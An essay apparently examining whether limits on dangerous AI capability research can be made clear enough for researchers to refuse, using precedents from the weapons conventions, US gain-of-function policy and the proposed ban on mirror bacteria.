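# Can dangerous AI capability work be defined sharply enough for researchers to refuse it?

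## What a line must do before a researcher can refuse to cross it

Capability work is research or engineering that makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same with less computing power. It includes training larger models, inventing more efficient algorithms, and writing software that lets a model operate a computer by itself. Nearly all of this work has ordinary uses, but some of it may also speed the development of AI systems that help people make weapons or break into computer networks, or that nobody can control. A researcher who doesn't want to contribute to those outcomes has to know which tasks lead to them.

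The line is clearer in biology, at least in the central cases. A biologist asked to make anthrax easier to spray knows what her employer wants, and she can cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned such weapons since the 1970s, as a reason to refuse. An AI engineer asked to speed up a training run (the long computation in which a model learns from data) knows far less about what his work will be used for. The finished model may tutor schoolchildren, write attack code, or both, and his part of the software would look the same in every case. Whether AI researchers could draw an equally clear line depends first on how hard it is to separate the harmless uses of their work from the dangerous ones.

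### Why general capability gains are dual-use

Knowledge or technology is dual-use if people can use it for both beneficial and harmful ends without changing it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which discusses AI systems that carry out research, notes that scientific knowledge is commonly dual-use. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a drug-discovery model that had the objective of minimizing toxicity. Reversing that objective produced tens of thousands of toxic candidates within hours, because nearly everything that made the model good at finding medicines also made it good at finding poisons. A list of candidates is still some way from a weapon, since somebody has to make the substance.

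The reversal in that case was a separate act, and a chemist could have refused to perform it. Gains in general capability often involve no separate act that a researcher could refuse. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software and writing exploits, code that takes advantage of those flaws. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), the model reproduced vulnerabilities and built a working demonstration of an attack on the first attempt in 83.1% of test cases. Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave it to selected companies and organizations so they could use the same abilities to find and fix flaws in their own code.

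How the model became good at hacking matters to anyone thinking of refusing such work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the company's account of the defensive programme, calls the model's strength in security "a direct result" of its broader skill at coding. A model that can understand and modify complex software can also find its flaws. If that is right, everyone who made the model better at programming also made it better at hacking, whether or not they thought about hacking. In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), an outside researcher instead suspects that Anthropic trained the model directly on cyberattacks by reinforcement learning, a method in which a model practises tasks and a score rewards success. If so, some people at the company built practice attacks and almost certainly knew what they were building.

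The public evidence does not settle the dispute. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the independent research organization Epoch AI, combined about fifteen security benchmarks and put the model roughly seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. Those benchmarks mostly measure how well a model writes exploits. Epoch was less sure that the model was much better than its predecessors at discovering flaws. In curl, a heavily audited code library, the model found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Targeted training might produce a jump concentrated in one skill. On the other hand, the UK government's AI Security Institute described the model as a step up in a field where performance was already rising fast, and noted that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. General improvement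 probably explains much of the progress over those two years, even if something more specific explains the latest jump.

It is therefore fair to call general capability gains dual-use by default. Harmful uses come with the beneficial ones unless someone works to separate them, and the separation is seldom clean. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a survey of open problems in AI safety, observes that capabilities and risks generally increase together as systems gain autonomy, generality and intelligence. It also discusses machine unlearning, a family of techniques for removing particular abilities from a trained model. Unlearning can make a model safer, but it sacrifices some good uses of the abilities it removes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar problem in biology and chemistry, where governments want to limit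 harmful uses while enabling beneficial research, but the same tools serve both.

### Refusal is harder to guide than regulation

Anthropic could restrict access to Mythos Preview because the model already existed and the company had tested it. A regulator has similar advantages. It can demand documents, order tests, hear both sides, rule after the fact and amend a bad rule. A researcher deciding whether to accept a task has none of these advantages and must decide alone, beforehand, on what she can see. She doesn't have to prove her case, so she can decline on a suspicion that would never satisfy a court, but a suspicion is hard to explain to a manager and harder to share with colleagues.

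Legal theorists distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, from standards, such as an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) explained the difference by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas a court or other adjudicator decides what a standard requires afterwards, when applying it to what somebody has already done. Rules typically take more work to create, because somebody must work out the answers in advance, while standards tend to take more work to use, both for the person wondering what they permit and for the adjudicator. Kaplow concluded that people are more likely to follow a command when they can easily work out how it applies to what they are about to do.

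A pledge to avoid "work that dangerously advances AI" is a standard that no court will ever apply. An engineer has to decide for himself whether making a training run faster counts as a dangerous advance, probably under some pressure to reach the convenient answer. Someone who means to refuse such work therefore needs something close to a rule in Kaplow's sense, with its content settled before the work begins.

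Rules can forbid harmless conduct (overinclusion) and allow harmful conduct (underinclusion), and a researcher refusing alone has no judge to correct either error. Adding detail may not help, because a more exact limit can be a worse proxy for the danger. People can also decide a rule's content in advance without much detail. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) treats the precision of a command and the time at which it gets its content as separate matters, so a two-word ban can be as much a rule as a 200-page statute.

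### "No gas" and "some gas"

The best-known argument for very simple limits comes from the study of war. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) asked how opponents who cannot negotiate still manage to observe limits. He argued that they settle on whatever stands out to both of them, and he tested the idea with small, informal experiments. In one, two players commanded opposing forces on the same map, and each had to draw a line for their troops to occupy without consulting the other. The troops would clash if the lines overlapped or left a gap. Fourteen players on each side drew their line along the river. The other 15 drew 14 different lines. In principle, a road might have served as well as the river, but the map had several roads and nothing to show which one to choose.

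Extra information could make it harder for people to coordinate. Schelling asked pairs of people with incomes of $100 and $150 to divide a tax bill of $25 without talking, and most chose shares in proportion to income. When he added details such as family size and spending habits, most chose an even split. The added facts may all have been relevant to a fair division, but they made it harder to guess which facts the other person would use.

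Schelling then turned to poison gas, which the main European belligerents of the Second World War did not use against each other on the battlefield. They could have allowed gas only against soldiers, only in defence, or only after a warning, and some of these limits might have been more impartial between the two sides. But "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and in what circumstances, while "no gas" is "simple and unambiguous". Similarly, he argued that the belligerents in the Korean War could recognize a line between atomic weapons and all others, but would have found it much harder to settle tacitly on a maximum size of bomb. He concluded that, in general, tacit agreements need terms that differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree.

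Researchers who refuse a task face a similar coordination problem. If one engineer declines, the manager can ask another, so the refusal will have little effect unless the next engineer recognizes the same line. A limit that allows "some" capability work leaves the same kinds of questions open as "some gas" did: how large a speed-up, for which model, and with what safeguards. "No capability work" is as simple as "no gas", but few would adopt it because it would rule out most of what AI researchers do. They would need a limit between the two that is as easy to recognize as a river.

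The comparison is weak on enforcement, however. In a later version of the passage, quoted in the blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, Schelling added that any understanding about gas was reciprocal, and that only the threat of reciprocal use could enforce it. An army that broke the limit could expect gas in return. A researcher who takes on a task that a colleague has refused faces no such retaliation, and may well be promoted for it. So although a clear line lets many researchers refuse the same work, it doesn't give them a reason to refuse.

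### Six conditions for a usable line

These arguments, together with the facts about dual-use, suggest six conditions against which to judge any proposed limit.

- The researcher can know the answer in advance. A limit that depends on how an experiment turns out comes too late for the person deciding whether to run it.
- The facts that decide the matter are visible from the researcher's own desk. A company may divide the building of a model among many teams, and a limit on the whole project is of little use to someone who sees one part of it.
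- Colleagues read the limit alike. Otherwise each refusal is a private judgement, and the task simply moves to whoever judges differently.
- The limit is wide enough to catch the danger. How much of the dangerous work it catches is its coverage. A rule against giving models sinister names would be perfectly clear and would have no coverage at all.
- The limit is narrow enough to spare ordinary work. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns that broad suppression could impede medicine and defensive research, and recommends aiming controls at dangerous capabilities, users and actions instead of whole fields of science.
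- The limit lasts as technology changes. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that probes its models for dangerous abilities, told Axios in April 2026 that other companies would release models with powers like those of Mythos Preview within six to 18 months. A line drawn around the strongest model of one spring could soon run through the middle of the ordinary market.

A line is sharp if researchers can apply it beforehand, using what they can see, and reach the same result as their colleagues. Sharpness is separate from coverage, which is how much of the dangerous work the line includes, and it is easy to gain one by sacrificing the other. Coverage also conflicts with narrowness, which is how little beneficial work the line rules out, when the same work serves both good and bad ends, as is usually the case in AI.

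### Five tasks to try the lines on

The following five jobs are invented, but a manager, supervisor or client might plausibly ask for any of them. They serve as test cases for every proposed line, to show which jobs it would permit and which it would rule out.

In Task A, an engineer at a large AI company speeds up the data pipeline for a training run. This software feeds training data to the chips, and when it lags, expensive chips stand idle. The engineer knows the run is among the biggest the company has attempted, but nobody has told her what the finished model will be able to do, and nobody can be sure until it exists. Her code would work equally well for a model that forecasts the weather.

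In Task B, a researcher builds training exercises for coding agents, which are models that write, run and correct software with little supervision. Each exercise pairs a problem, such as a faulty program, with an automatic check that scores the agent's solution. The researcher's company sells the agents to businesses that want websites and accounting tools. Agents that become good at these exercises may also become good at breaking into software or doing the company's own AI research.

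In Task C, a doctoral student finds a method that halves the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard. His experiments run on a handful of university chips. If he publishes, hospitals and small laboratories will be able to train models they could not previously afford, and a large company with a fixed budget will be able to train as though it had twice as many chips.

In Task D, an evaluator measures whether a new model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. A developer cannot guard against an ability it does not know about, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats this kind of testing as necessary for assessing certain hazards. To test well, the evaluator must draw out the most dangerous help the model can give. The same document cautions that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities, beyond only testing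 for them, could be sensitive to share.

In Task E, a biologist trains a genome model on viruses that infect humans. The model learns patterns in genetic sequences much as a language model learns patterns in text. The biologist hopes to predict which mutations will let a virus escape existing vaccines, so that manufacturers can prepare new ones. Someone else might use the same predictions to choose mutations for a virus they are making. The biologist also plans to put the model online for other laboratories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says governments face a difficult choice between restricting open biological tools and supporting their development.

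## The ban on weaponizing pathogens and its unclear edges

The comparison with biology rests mainly on the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty of 15 short articles that entered into force in 1975. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs guide *Biological Weapons Convention* counts 189 member states. The treaty offers little help to a biologist who wants to refuse an experiment that might make a flu virus spread more easily, in a laboratory working to prevent the next pandemic. Since 2004, American scientists and officials have been trying to define which such experiments are too dangerous, and they have changed the definition several times, most recently in July 2026.

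### What the two weapons conventions forbid

The first clause of Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, making or keeping germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that peaceful purposes, such as preventing disease, don't justify. The second clause, in the text that the US National Academies reprint, also bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use them "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict".

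Neither clause names a germ. The article is a purpose test, a rule that forbids an activity based on what it is for. A vaccine laboratory may keep anthrax, for example, but a munitions plant may not. The article also refers to types and quantities, which give outsiders some evidence of purpose, since testing a vaccine takes far less anthrax than arming a missile. Because the article has no list, it also covers germs discovered or engineered after diplomats drafted it, and it has lasted half a century without amendment.

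A purpose test is weak because people can hide their purposes. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then ran a secret weapons programme for about two decades, much of it through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization with tens of thousands of employees. Some of them did work that a vaccine maker might also have done, and knew only a cover story about why they were doing it. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who left for the United States in 1992, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were secretly doing the same. A researcher in such a place may not learn the purpose of her work for many years, if at all.

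People can dispute a project's purpose even when nobody hides it from those doing the work. In 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet to find out how well it worked. US officials considered the project defensive and lawful. Some arms control specialists thought it broke the treaty's clause on weapons, which, unlike the clause on germs, does not mention protective purposes.

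The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines a similar test with lists. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and keeps only types and amounts that fit that purpose. It also sorts the chemicals that most concern inspectors into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains substances with few or no uses outside warfare, including the nerve agent sarin. Schedule 2 contains chemicals with some small-scale civilian uses, and Schedule 3 contains those that industry uses in large amounts. Companies that make scheduled chemicals may have to report them and admit inspectors, and the rules are strictest for Schedule 1.

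The chemical weapons ban covers more than the chemicals listed in its schedules. Chlorine is not listed, because factories and water companies use so much of it, yet international investigators concluded that Syrian forces had used it as a chemical weapon. Member states added the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 only in 2019, a year after one was used in an attack in the English city of Salisbury, although the purpose test had always covered them. Having both a list and a purpose test helps a chemist who wants to refuse weapons work, because the chemist can recognize a request for a Schedule 1 chemical immediately and apply the purpose test to anything the list omits. The biological weapons treaty has no comparable list.

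### Defining dangerous experiments by their results

A purpose test doesn't cover a scientist who means well but creates something dangerous. After someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, a US National Research Council committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink studied that problem. Its 2004 report, usually called the Fink report, listed seven kinds of experiment that experts should discuss before anyone carried them out or published them in full. Six would make a germ able to defeat a vaccine, resist useful drugs, cause worse disease, spread more easily, infect new species or escape detection. The seventh would make a germ or toxin usable as a weapon.

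The committee wanted the experiments reviewed, not banned, because they might also help improve a vaccine or recognize a dangerous strain in the wild. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) call the resulting framework the "most technically mature attempt" to govern capabilities for mass harm by thresholds. If they are right, the framework's later history is a fair indication of how well anyone can define dangerous research by its content.

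The hardest case arose in late 2011, after two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had produced forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists use as stand-ins for people. Both men wanted to know whether the virus could start a human pandemic. In January 2012 they and other leading flu researchers, about 40 people, promised to stop work that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They exempted studies of how well naturally occurring strains spread. The moratorium was planned for 60 days but lasted a year. When the researchers ended it, they asked colleagues to keep waiting in the United States and other countries that had not yet settled the conditions for such work.

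Of all the attempts to limit this research, the moratorium came closest to a collective refusal. It covered only one virus and one property, so flu researchers could usually tell whether an experiment fell under it. It was also easy to keep, because few laboratories could do the work and everyone expected the pause to end. But a scientist could have tried to make a different virus more transmissible without breaking the moratorium.

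The US government's policy on dual-use research of concern, which followed in March 2012, was broader. Officials reviewed a project if it involved any of 15 listed germs and toxins and could reasonably be expected to produce one of seven results, most of them close to Fink's. The first condition was easy to check, because biologists know which germs and toxins they work with. But limiting the policy to a list also left out research on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS.

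In October 2014, after a series of accidents in federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives a germ new or stronger abilities. The pause covered only projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the airways. Scientists complained that it also stopped work on animal models for testing treatments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had to review the cases one by one. Francis Collins, its director at the time, later said the pause had halted 21 projects and the agency had exempted ten of them.

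One disputed project was a study of bat coronaviruses by the EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2016 NIH staff wrote that part of the plan appeared to fall under the pause. EcoHealth replied that no one had shown that the virus it planned to alter caused disease in people. NIH accepted that the pause did not apply, on condition that the researchers stop and report if an altered virus grew much better than its parent. In 2024 a congresswoman asked Lawrence Tabak, then NIH's second-in-command, whether the agency had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan. He answered that it depended on the definition, and that in the generic sense the agency had.

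Officials replaced the pause in 2017 with a rule based on a germ's properties. It called for special review of work expected to create or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. This meant a germ that researchers had made more transmissible or more harmful, and that would probably spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious disease. The rule could cover germs that a short list left out, but it was unclear what an altered germ should be compared with. In 2022 researchers at Boston University described a virus that combined parts of two variants of the COVID-19 virus. It was deadlier in laboratory mice than one parent and less deadly than the other. Critics compared it with the milder parent and saw a gain of function, while the university compared it with the deadlier one and denied any gain. An NIH official said the university should have consulted the agency first.

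A 2024 policy widened the list of pathogens and merged the two existing review systems. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025 and institutions had prepared for it. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

### From review to prohibition

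The White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) defined dangerous gain-of-function research as work that makes a disease-causing agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible. To meet the definition, a project had to "seek or achieve" one of seven outcomes and be capable of significant consequences for society. The outcomes were nearly the same as those of 2012, but the order dropped the list of 15 germs. It suspended federal funding for such research and gave officials 120 days to write a full policy. The magazine Reason (2025) reported that September that they had missed the deadline. They finished the policy in July 2026.

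The word "achieve" is hard to apply when deciding whether to run an experiment, because a researcher cannot know what it will achieve until she has run it. The United States Government (2026) partly fixed this in its Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research. The ban now covers research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the outcomes, so a researcher can judge an experiment's aim and risk beforehand. It also covers animal and plant hosts, and a footnote adds mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image molecules.

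The same seven outcomes also define a reviewable class, called potential dangerous gain-of-function research. A project belongs to this class if relevant experts would expect a listed outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", though not if they consider the outcome technically possible but highly unlikely. A biologist must therefore judge whether the likelihood of a listed outcome is highly unlikely, non-trivial or substantial, and the policy gives no number for any of these levels. The boundary between banned and reviewable research is thus one of degree, which is the difficulty Schelling saw in "some gas".

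Much of the remaining text concerns who decides. The lead researcher must state in writing whether her project falls into either class. If it may, she and a committee of at least five specialists at her institution analyze its risks and benefits. A single national body then reviews any project an agency is considering funding, within 90 days if practicable. It may also audit up to a quarter of the statements from researchers who reported no such risk. If unexpected results suggest that permitted work has become dangerous gain-of-function research, the researcher must halt it immediately and report it within 24 hours. If she violates the rules, she can lose federal funding for up to five years.

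The policy replaces what its drafters call a list-based approach with a risk-based one. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that this moves attention from a limited set of pathogens to the possible consequences of the research. Those consequences are what matter, but they are harder for a researcher to identify than the pathogen. The policy also still takes purpose into account. It does not prohibit the development of essential medical countermeasures, such as vaccines against bioterrorism, and a footnote to the definition calls for weighing their benefit against the possible harm. The prohibition is meant for research whose benefits never justify its risks, yet applying it requires weighing the two in some cases.

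The American Society for Microbiology objected to the new line, saying that its categories are broad. It also said that shutting down such work would impede responses to future outbreaks, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of gain-of-function work, welcomed the policy. He argues in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that case-by-case review of the grey zone is a strength, because no list could cover everything that biologists might try.

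Nobody yet knows how the reviewers will draw the line. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects already flagged as potentially dangerous remain paused until NIH has its own rules. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still showed them as paused in mid-November 2026.

The bird flu experiments show how much the successive definitions mattered. The science stayed much the same, while its official status changed like this:

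| Date | Status of work to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals |
|---|---|
| Before 2012 | Eligible for ordinary NIH funding |
| January 2012 | Leading researchers stop voluntarily |
| March 2012 | Dual-use research of concern, open to federal funding with safeguards |
| October 2014 | No new federal funding |
| December 2017 | Open to federal funding after special review; officials clear new projects by Kawaoka and Fouchier in 2018 |
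| May 2025 | Federal funding suspended |
| July 2026 | Federal funding prohibited, on Wain-Hobson's reading |

A virologist who refused whatever the authorities considered too dangerous would have had to change her mind several times. If she had followed only the weapons ban, she could have accepted the work throughout, because its purpose was peaceful.

### Is a clear core enough?

The core of the weapons ban is clear because work that looks like weapons-making usually has a hostile purpose. Filling a warhead with plague, for example, almost never has a peaceful purpose, and a colleague can see that it is wrong without legal training. The bird flu experiments had a good purpose, but the danger lay in a result that nobody had yet obtained. Judging such an experiment requires predicting the result, choosing a germ to compare it with, and deciding how much risk to accept for a possible vaccine.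 Specialists disagree about each of these, so governments have resorted to lists and committees. A committee at least rules before the work begins, so a biologist with a doubtful case can get an answer in time to act on it.

There is a good argument that a refusal norm doesn't need a sharp boundary. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule against vehicles in a park, which plainly excludes cars even if nobody can say whether it excludes roller skates. Similarly, biologists have argued about bird flu research for about fifteen years, and neither side has concluded that making weapons is acceptable. A refusal norm needs enough obvious cases for people to recognize a violation and support whoever refuses to take part. Researchers with stricter views can still refuse more work without the whole profession agreeing with them.

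The argument works for the weapons ban, but it doesn't establish how much of the danger lies in the core. Few biologists are ever asked to make a weapon, and most of those who are would presumably refuse even without a treaty. The scientists whose behaviour a norm might change are mostly well-meaning people working near the edge. A virus that escapes from their laboratory will spread just as far as one released on purpose. The flu strain that went around the world in 1977 was so similar to strains from the 1950s that many virologists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, which could have happened without anyone intending harm.

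Scientists disagree about whether research at the edge of the ban is that dangerous. Anthony Fauci, whose institute at the NIH had funded the bird flu work, argued in 2012 that its benefits outweighed its risks, because a pandemic was more likely to arise in nature and scientists needed to stay ahead of it. Wain-Hobson (2026) replies in *The Fauci factor* that nobody had analysed risks against benefits before the experiments, and that virologists have never predicted a pandemic. His second point weakens the case for the benefits but does not show how large the risk is. Whoever is right, a ban on weapons does not address this dispute.

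AI researchers are mostly in the same position as the virologists. They could adopt the core of the weapons ban today, and an engineer asked to train a model for designing biological weapons could refuse on the same grounds as a biologist. But a test based on purpose would permit all five test tasks. The engineer in Task A wants to save computing time, and the student in Task C wants to make training cheaper. Even the evaluator in Task D, who draws out a model's most dangerous advice, does so to protect people. The biologist in Task E wants better vaccines. The US policy of 2026 also does not prohibit purely computational research like his unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern.

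The H5N1 moratorium suggests a way to go further without settling every unclear case. The flu researchers picked out one kind of experiment that worried them, without trying to decide which experiments are dangerous in general. They described it closely enough for their colleagues to recognize, and for a year they treated it much as biologists treat weapons work. They could do this because the virus had a name and they could describe the property they feared in a sentence.

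## The call not to build mirror bacteria

In December 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argued that no one should create mirror bacteria, living cells built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Nobody yet knows how to make one, and the 38 scientists who wrote the paper, from ten countries, thought the ability was probably at least a decade away. The flu researchers of 2012, by contrast, paused an experiment that two laboratories had already completed. The request about mirror bacteria is a useful precedent for anyone who hopes AI researchers will refuse to build superintelligence, AI that substantially outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, because it also names a product before the product exists.

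### Why a mirror cell might be dangerous

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life mostly uses left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed nucleotides in its DNA. Chemists can make the opposite forms, and a team reported the first mirror-image protein in 1992. The body's enzymes fit mirror molecules poorly and don't easily break them down. A mirror drug can therefore last longer in the body, and it tends to provoke a milder immune response. Zhu (2025), a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, counts dozens of mirror molecules under development as medicines.

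The same poor fit could be disastrous in a cell that multiplies. The immune system detects ordinary bacteria with receptors that fit their molecules, then cuts up their proteins and uses the fragments to trigger antibodies. In experiments that Adamala and colleagues cite, mirror proteins resisted being cut up and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and immune cells normally clear them, but mirror bacteria might keep growing.

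Mirror bacteria might also do well outdoors. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might not eat them. Mirror bacteria couldn't digest much ordinary food, but some common bacteria, including *E. coli*, can live on nutrients that have no handedness, and genetic engineers could enable a mirror strain to use ordinary sugar. The 38 scientists could not rule out a worst case in which mirror bacteria cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

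Nobody can check this prediction directly without making a mirror bacterium. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that such a cell would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. Other critics point out that glycans, a family of carbohydrates, already occur in both left- and right-handed forms, and that the immune system recognizes both. These are good reasons to doubt the worst case, but not to dismiss it. Even with considerable doubt, the call for a ban is reasonable because a ban would give up so little. The main practical use for mirror bacteria would be to manufacture mirror molecules, and chemists can make those in other ways.

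### Researchers who gave up their own project

Some of the people who signed had wanted to build mirror cells themselves. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes a 2019 workshop where about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists chose mirror bacteria as an exciting idea for the US National Science Foundation to fund. John Glass, who attended and later signed the call, recalled that nobody in the room specialized in immunology or infectious disease. That year the foundation awarded a $3 million grant to design and build mirror cells. According to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, recipients of the grant were among those who issued the warning, along with 16 members of national academies and two Nobel laureates.

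They changed their minds after outsiders warned them. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began studying the risk with money from the charity Open Philanthropy, and in 2022 he took his worries to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists, hoping one of them would find a mistake, but none did. Through late 2023 and early 2024 a growing group tried to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity, and eventually published a 299-page technical report alongside the article. Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant, said she was embarrassed not to have seen the danger first.

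The article's signatories asked governments and institutions not to permit research with the goal of creating mirror bacteria, and funders to announce that they will not pay for it. They included bacteria designed to die outside the laboratory, because mutations or mistakes could defeat the safeguards and a later engineer could remove them. They also opposed making a complete mirror genome or a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell. They wanted governments to consider monitoring purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA. They asked for no new restrictions on making mirror proteins and DNA for other purposes, such as drugs.

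The proposal combines a purpose test with a short list, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. A chemist making a mirror genome will know what she is making, even if she doesn't know why someone wants it, because she has to order or synthesize mirror nucleotides.

### The dispute over the mirror ribosome

The list leaves out the most contested step, which is building a mirror ribosome. A ribosome is the part of a cell that assembles proteins, and a mirror ribosome would assemble mirror proteins. Chemists now have to build these piece by piece, and Zhu's group needed nearly four years to make one fragment of about 470 amino acids. A mirror ribosome would speed up the search for mirror drugs, but every mirror cell would also need one.

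Five scholars, two of whom had signed the original call, agreed in *Issues in Science and Technology* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, but complained that chemists could read the call in two ways (Evans, Callender et al., 2025). It could allow any work up to the point where making a mirror cell becomes almost trivial, or it could forbid anything that could someday help, which might rule out much of biochemistry.

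To find a better place to stop, the five compared limits on other research. A report on human gene editing had approved edits for serious diseases but not for minor ones, and they thought this would fail because people disagree about which diseases are serious. By contrast, the line between editing a patient's own cells and making changes that the patient's children would inherit has held for about 50 years. Anyone can grasp it, and it marks a difference people care about. They then suggested five possible lines for mirror life, from the most cautious to the least:

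| First forbidden step | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| An ordinary ribosome built from scratch | Sacrifices useful research on ordinary biology |
| A mirror ribosome | Gives up a faster way to make mirror drugs |
| A membrane or cell wall around mirror machinery | Very close to a living cell, so hard to stop there |
| A mirror cell that can reproduce | Scientists would have little reason to build one that can't |
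| A mirror bacterium that can live outside the laboratory | Allows mirror bacteria, whose safeguards someone could remove |

Evans and colleagues did not formally choose among these, but they said the mirror ribosome could serve as the forbidden step for now. It would be obvious when someone had made one, and a mirror cell would not be viable without one, so other work could continue safely. Adamala also favours stopping there, because she thinks the path from a mirror ribosome to a mirror cell would be fairly straightforward.

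Zhu, who has been trying to build a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016, disagrees. His version is still years from completion, and he expects it to produce only short proteins of up to about 300 amino acids. A cell would need hundreds or thousands of other components, many of which biologists have not yet characterized. Nobody has assembled even an ordinary self-replicating cell from parts taken from living ones. Zhu proposes treating that achievement as the checkpoint, since a mirror version would be much harder to build, so governments would still have time to act. He adds that if scientists halted basic research over dangers this remote, they would need similar precautions in many other fields, including computer science.

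Zhu's checkpoint would be easy to recognize, but a chemist could not use it to decide which mirror molecules to refuse to make. It also assumes that researchers must build ordinary cells before mirror ones. Adamala and colleagues describe another route, converting a living bacterium into a mirror one step by step, although Zhu finds too little evidence that this would work. He has a personal stake, because a ban on mirror ribosomes would end research he has pursued for a decade, but he also knows better than almost anyone how difficult the remaining steps are.

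A US workshop in September 2025 did not resolve the argument. *Mirror Image Biology* (National Academies, 2026), the record of the meeting, lists Ellington among those who thought a mirror ribosome might be a red line. He had earlier compared the proposed ban to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime decades later. He now worried that someone could put a mirror ribosome into a self-copying mixture of purified cell parts and then enclose the mixture in a membrane. Joel Schneider, another participant, replied that large technical obstacles might remain even then.

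The lawyer Alta Charo told the same workshop that badly written bans often stop the wrong research. Some early bans on human cloning covered purely laboratory work as well as attempts to produce a baby, and early restrictions on fetal tissue covered embryos because legislators had defined a fetus as anything after fertilization. She also warned that a moratorium that doesn't state the conditions for ending it is effectively a prohibition.

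Institutions have agreed much more easily about the finished cell. UNESCO has recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells, which it cannot enforce. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other charities have said they will not fund research leading to mirror cells. The United Nations University's *Scientific Advisory Board Brief on Mirror Biology* rates the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended an international code of conduct and voluntary promises not to create mirror bacteria, but said rules for the technologies leading up to them needed more discussion. The US research ban of July 2026 also covers mirror organisms.

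Researchers seem to have complied so far, although complying is easy while nobody can build mirror bacteria. Contributors to Think Global Health, a health policy magazine, said they knew of no scientist who still had the long-term goal of creating mirror life. But some interest remains. *Mirror life at the crossroads*, a report on symposia in Japan, describes a speaker who presented the possible benefits of synthesizing mirror life, including new drugs and mirror silk, and estimated their economic value.

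### The pause before Asilomar

Biologists had asked one another to stop work before. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Other scientists objected and he postponed the experiment. In 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. Two of the ten, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had recently shown how to splice genes into bacteria.

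The letter asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that their strain did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The letter also urged scientists to think carefully before inserting other animal DNA, but did not ask them to stop. A biologist could tell whether the pause applied to her from the pieces of DNA she planned to join.

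Western laboratories appear to have kept to the pause, but the Soviet Union, which had just set up Biopreparat, carried on with recombinant DNA experiments.

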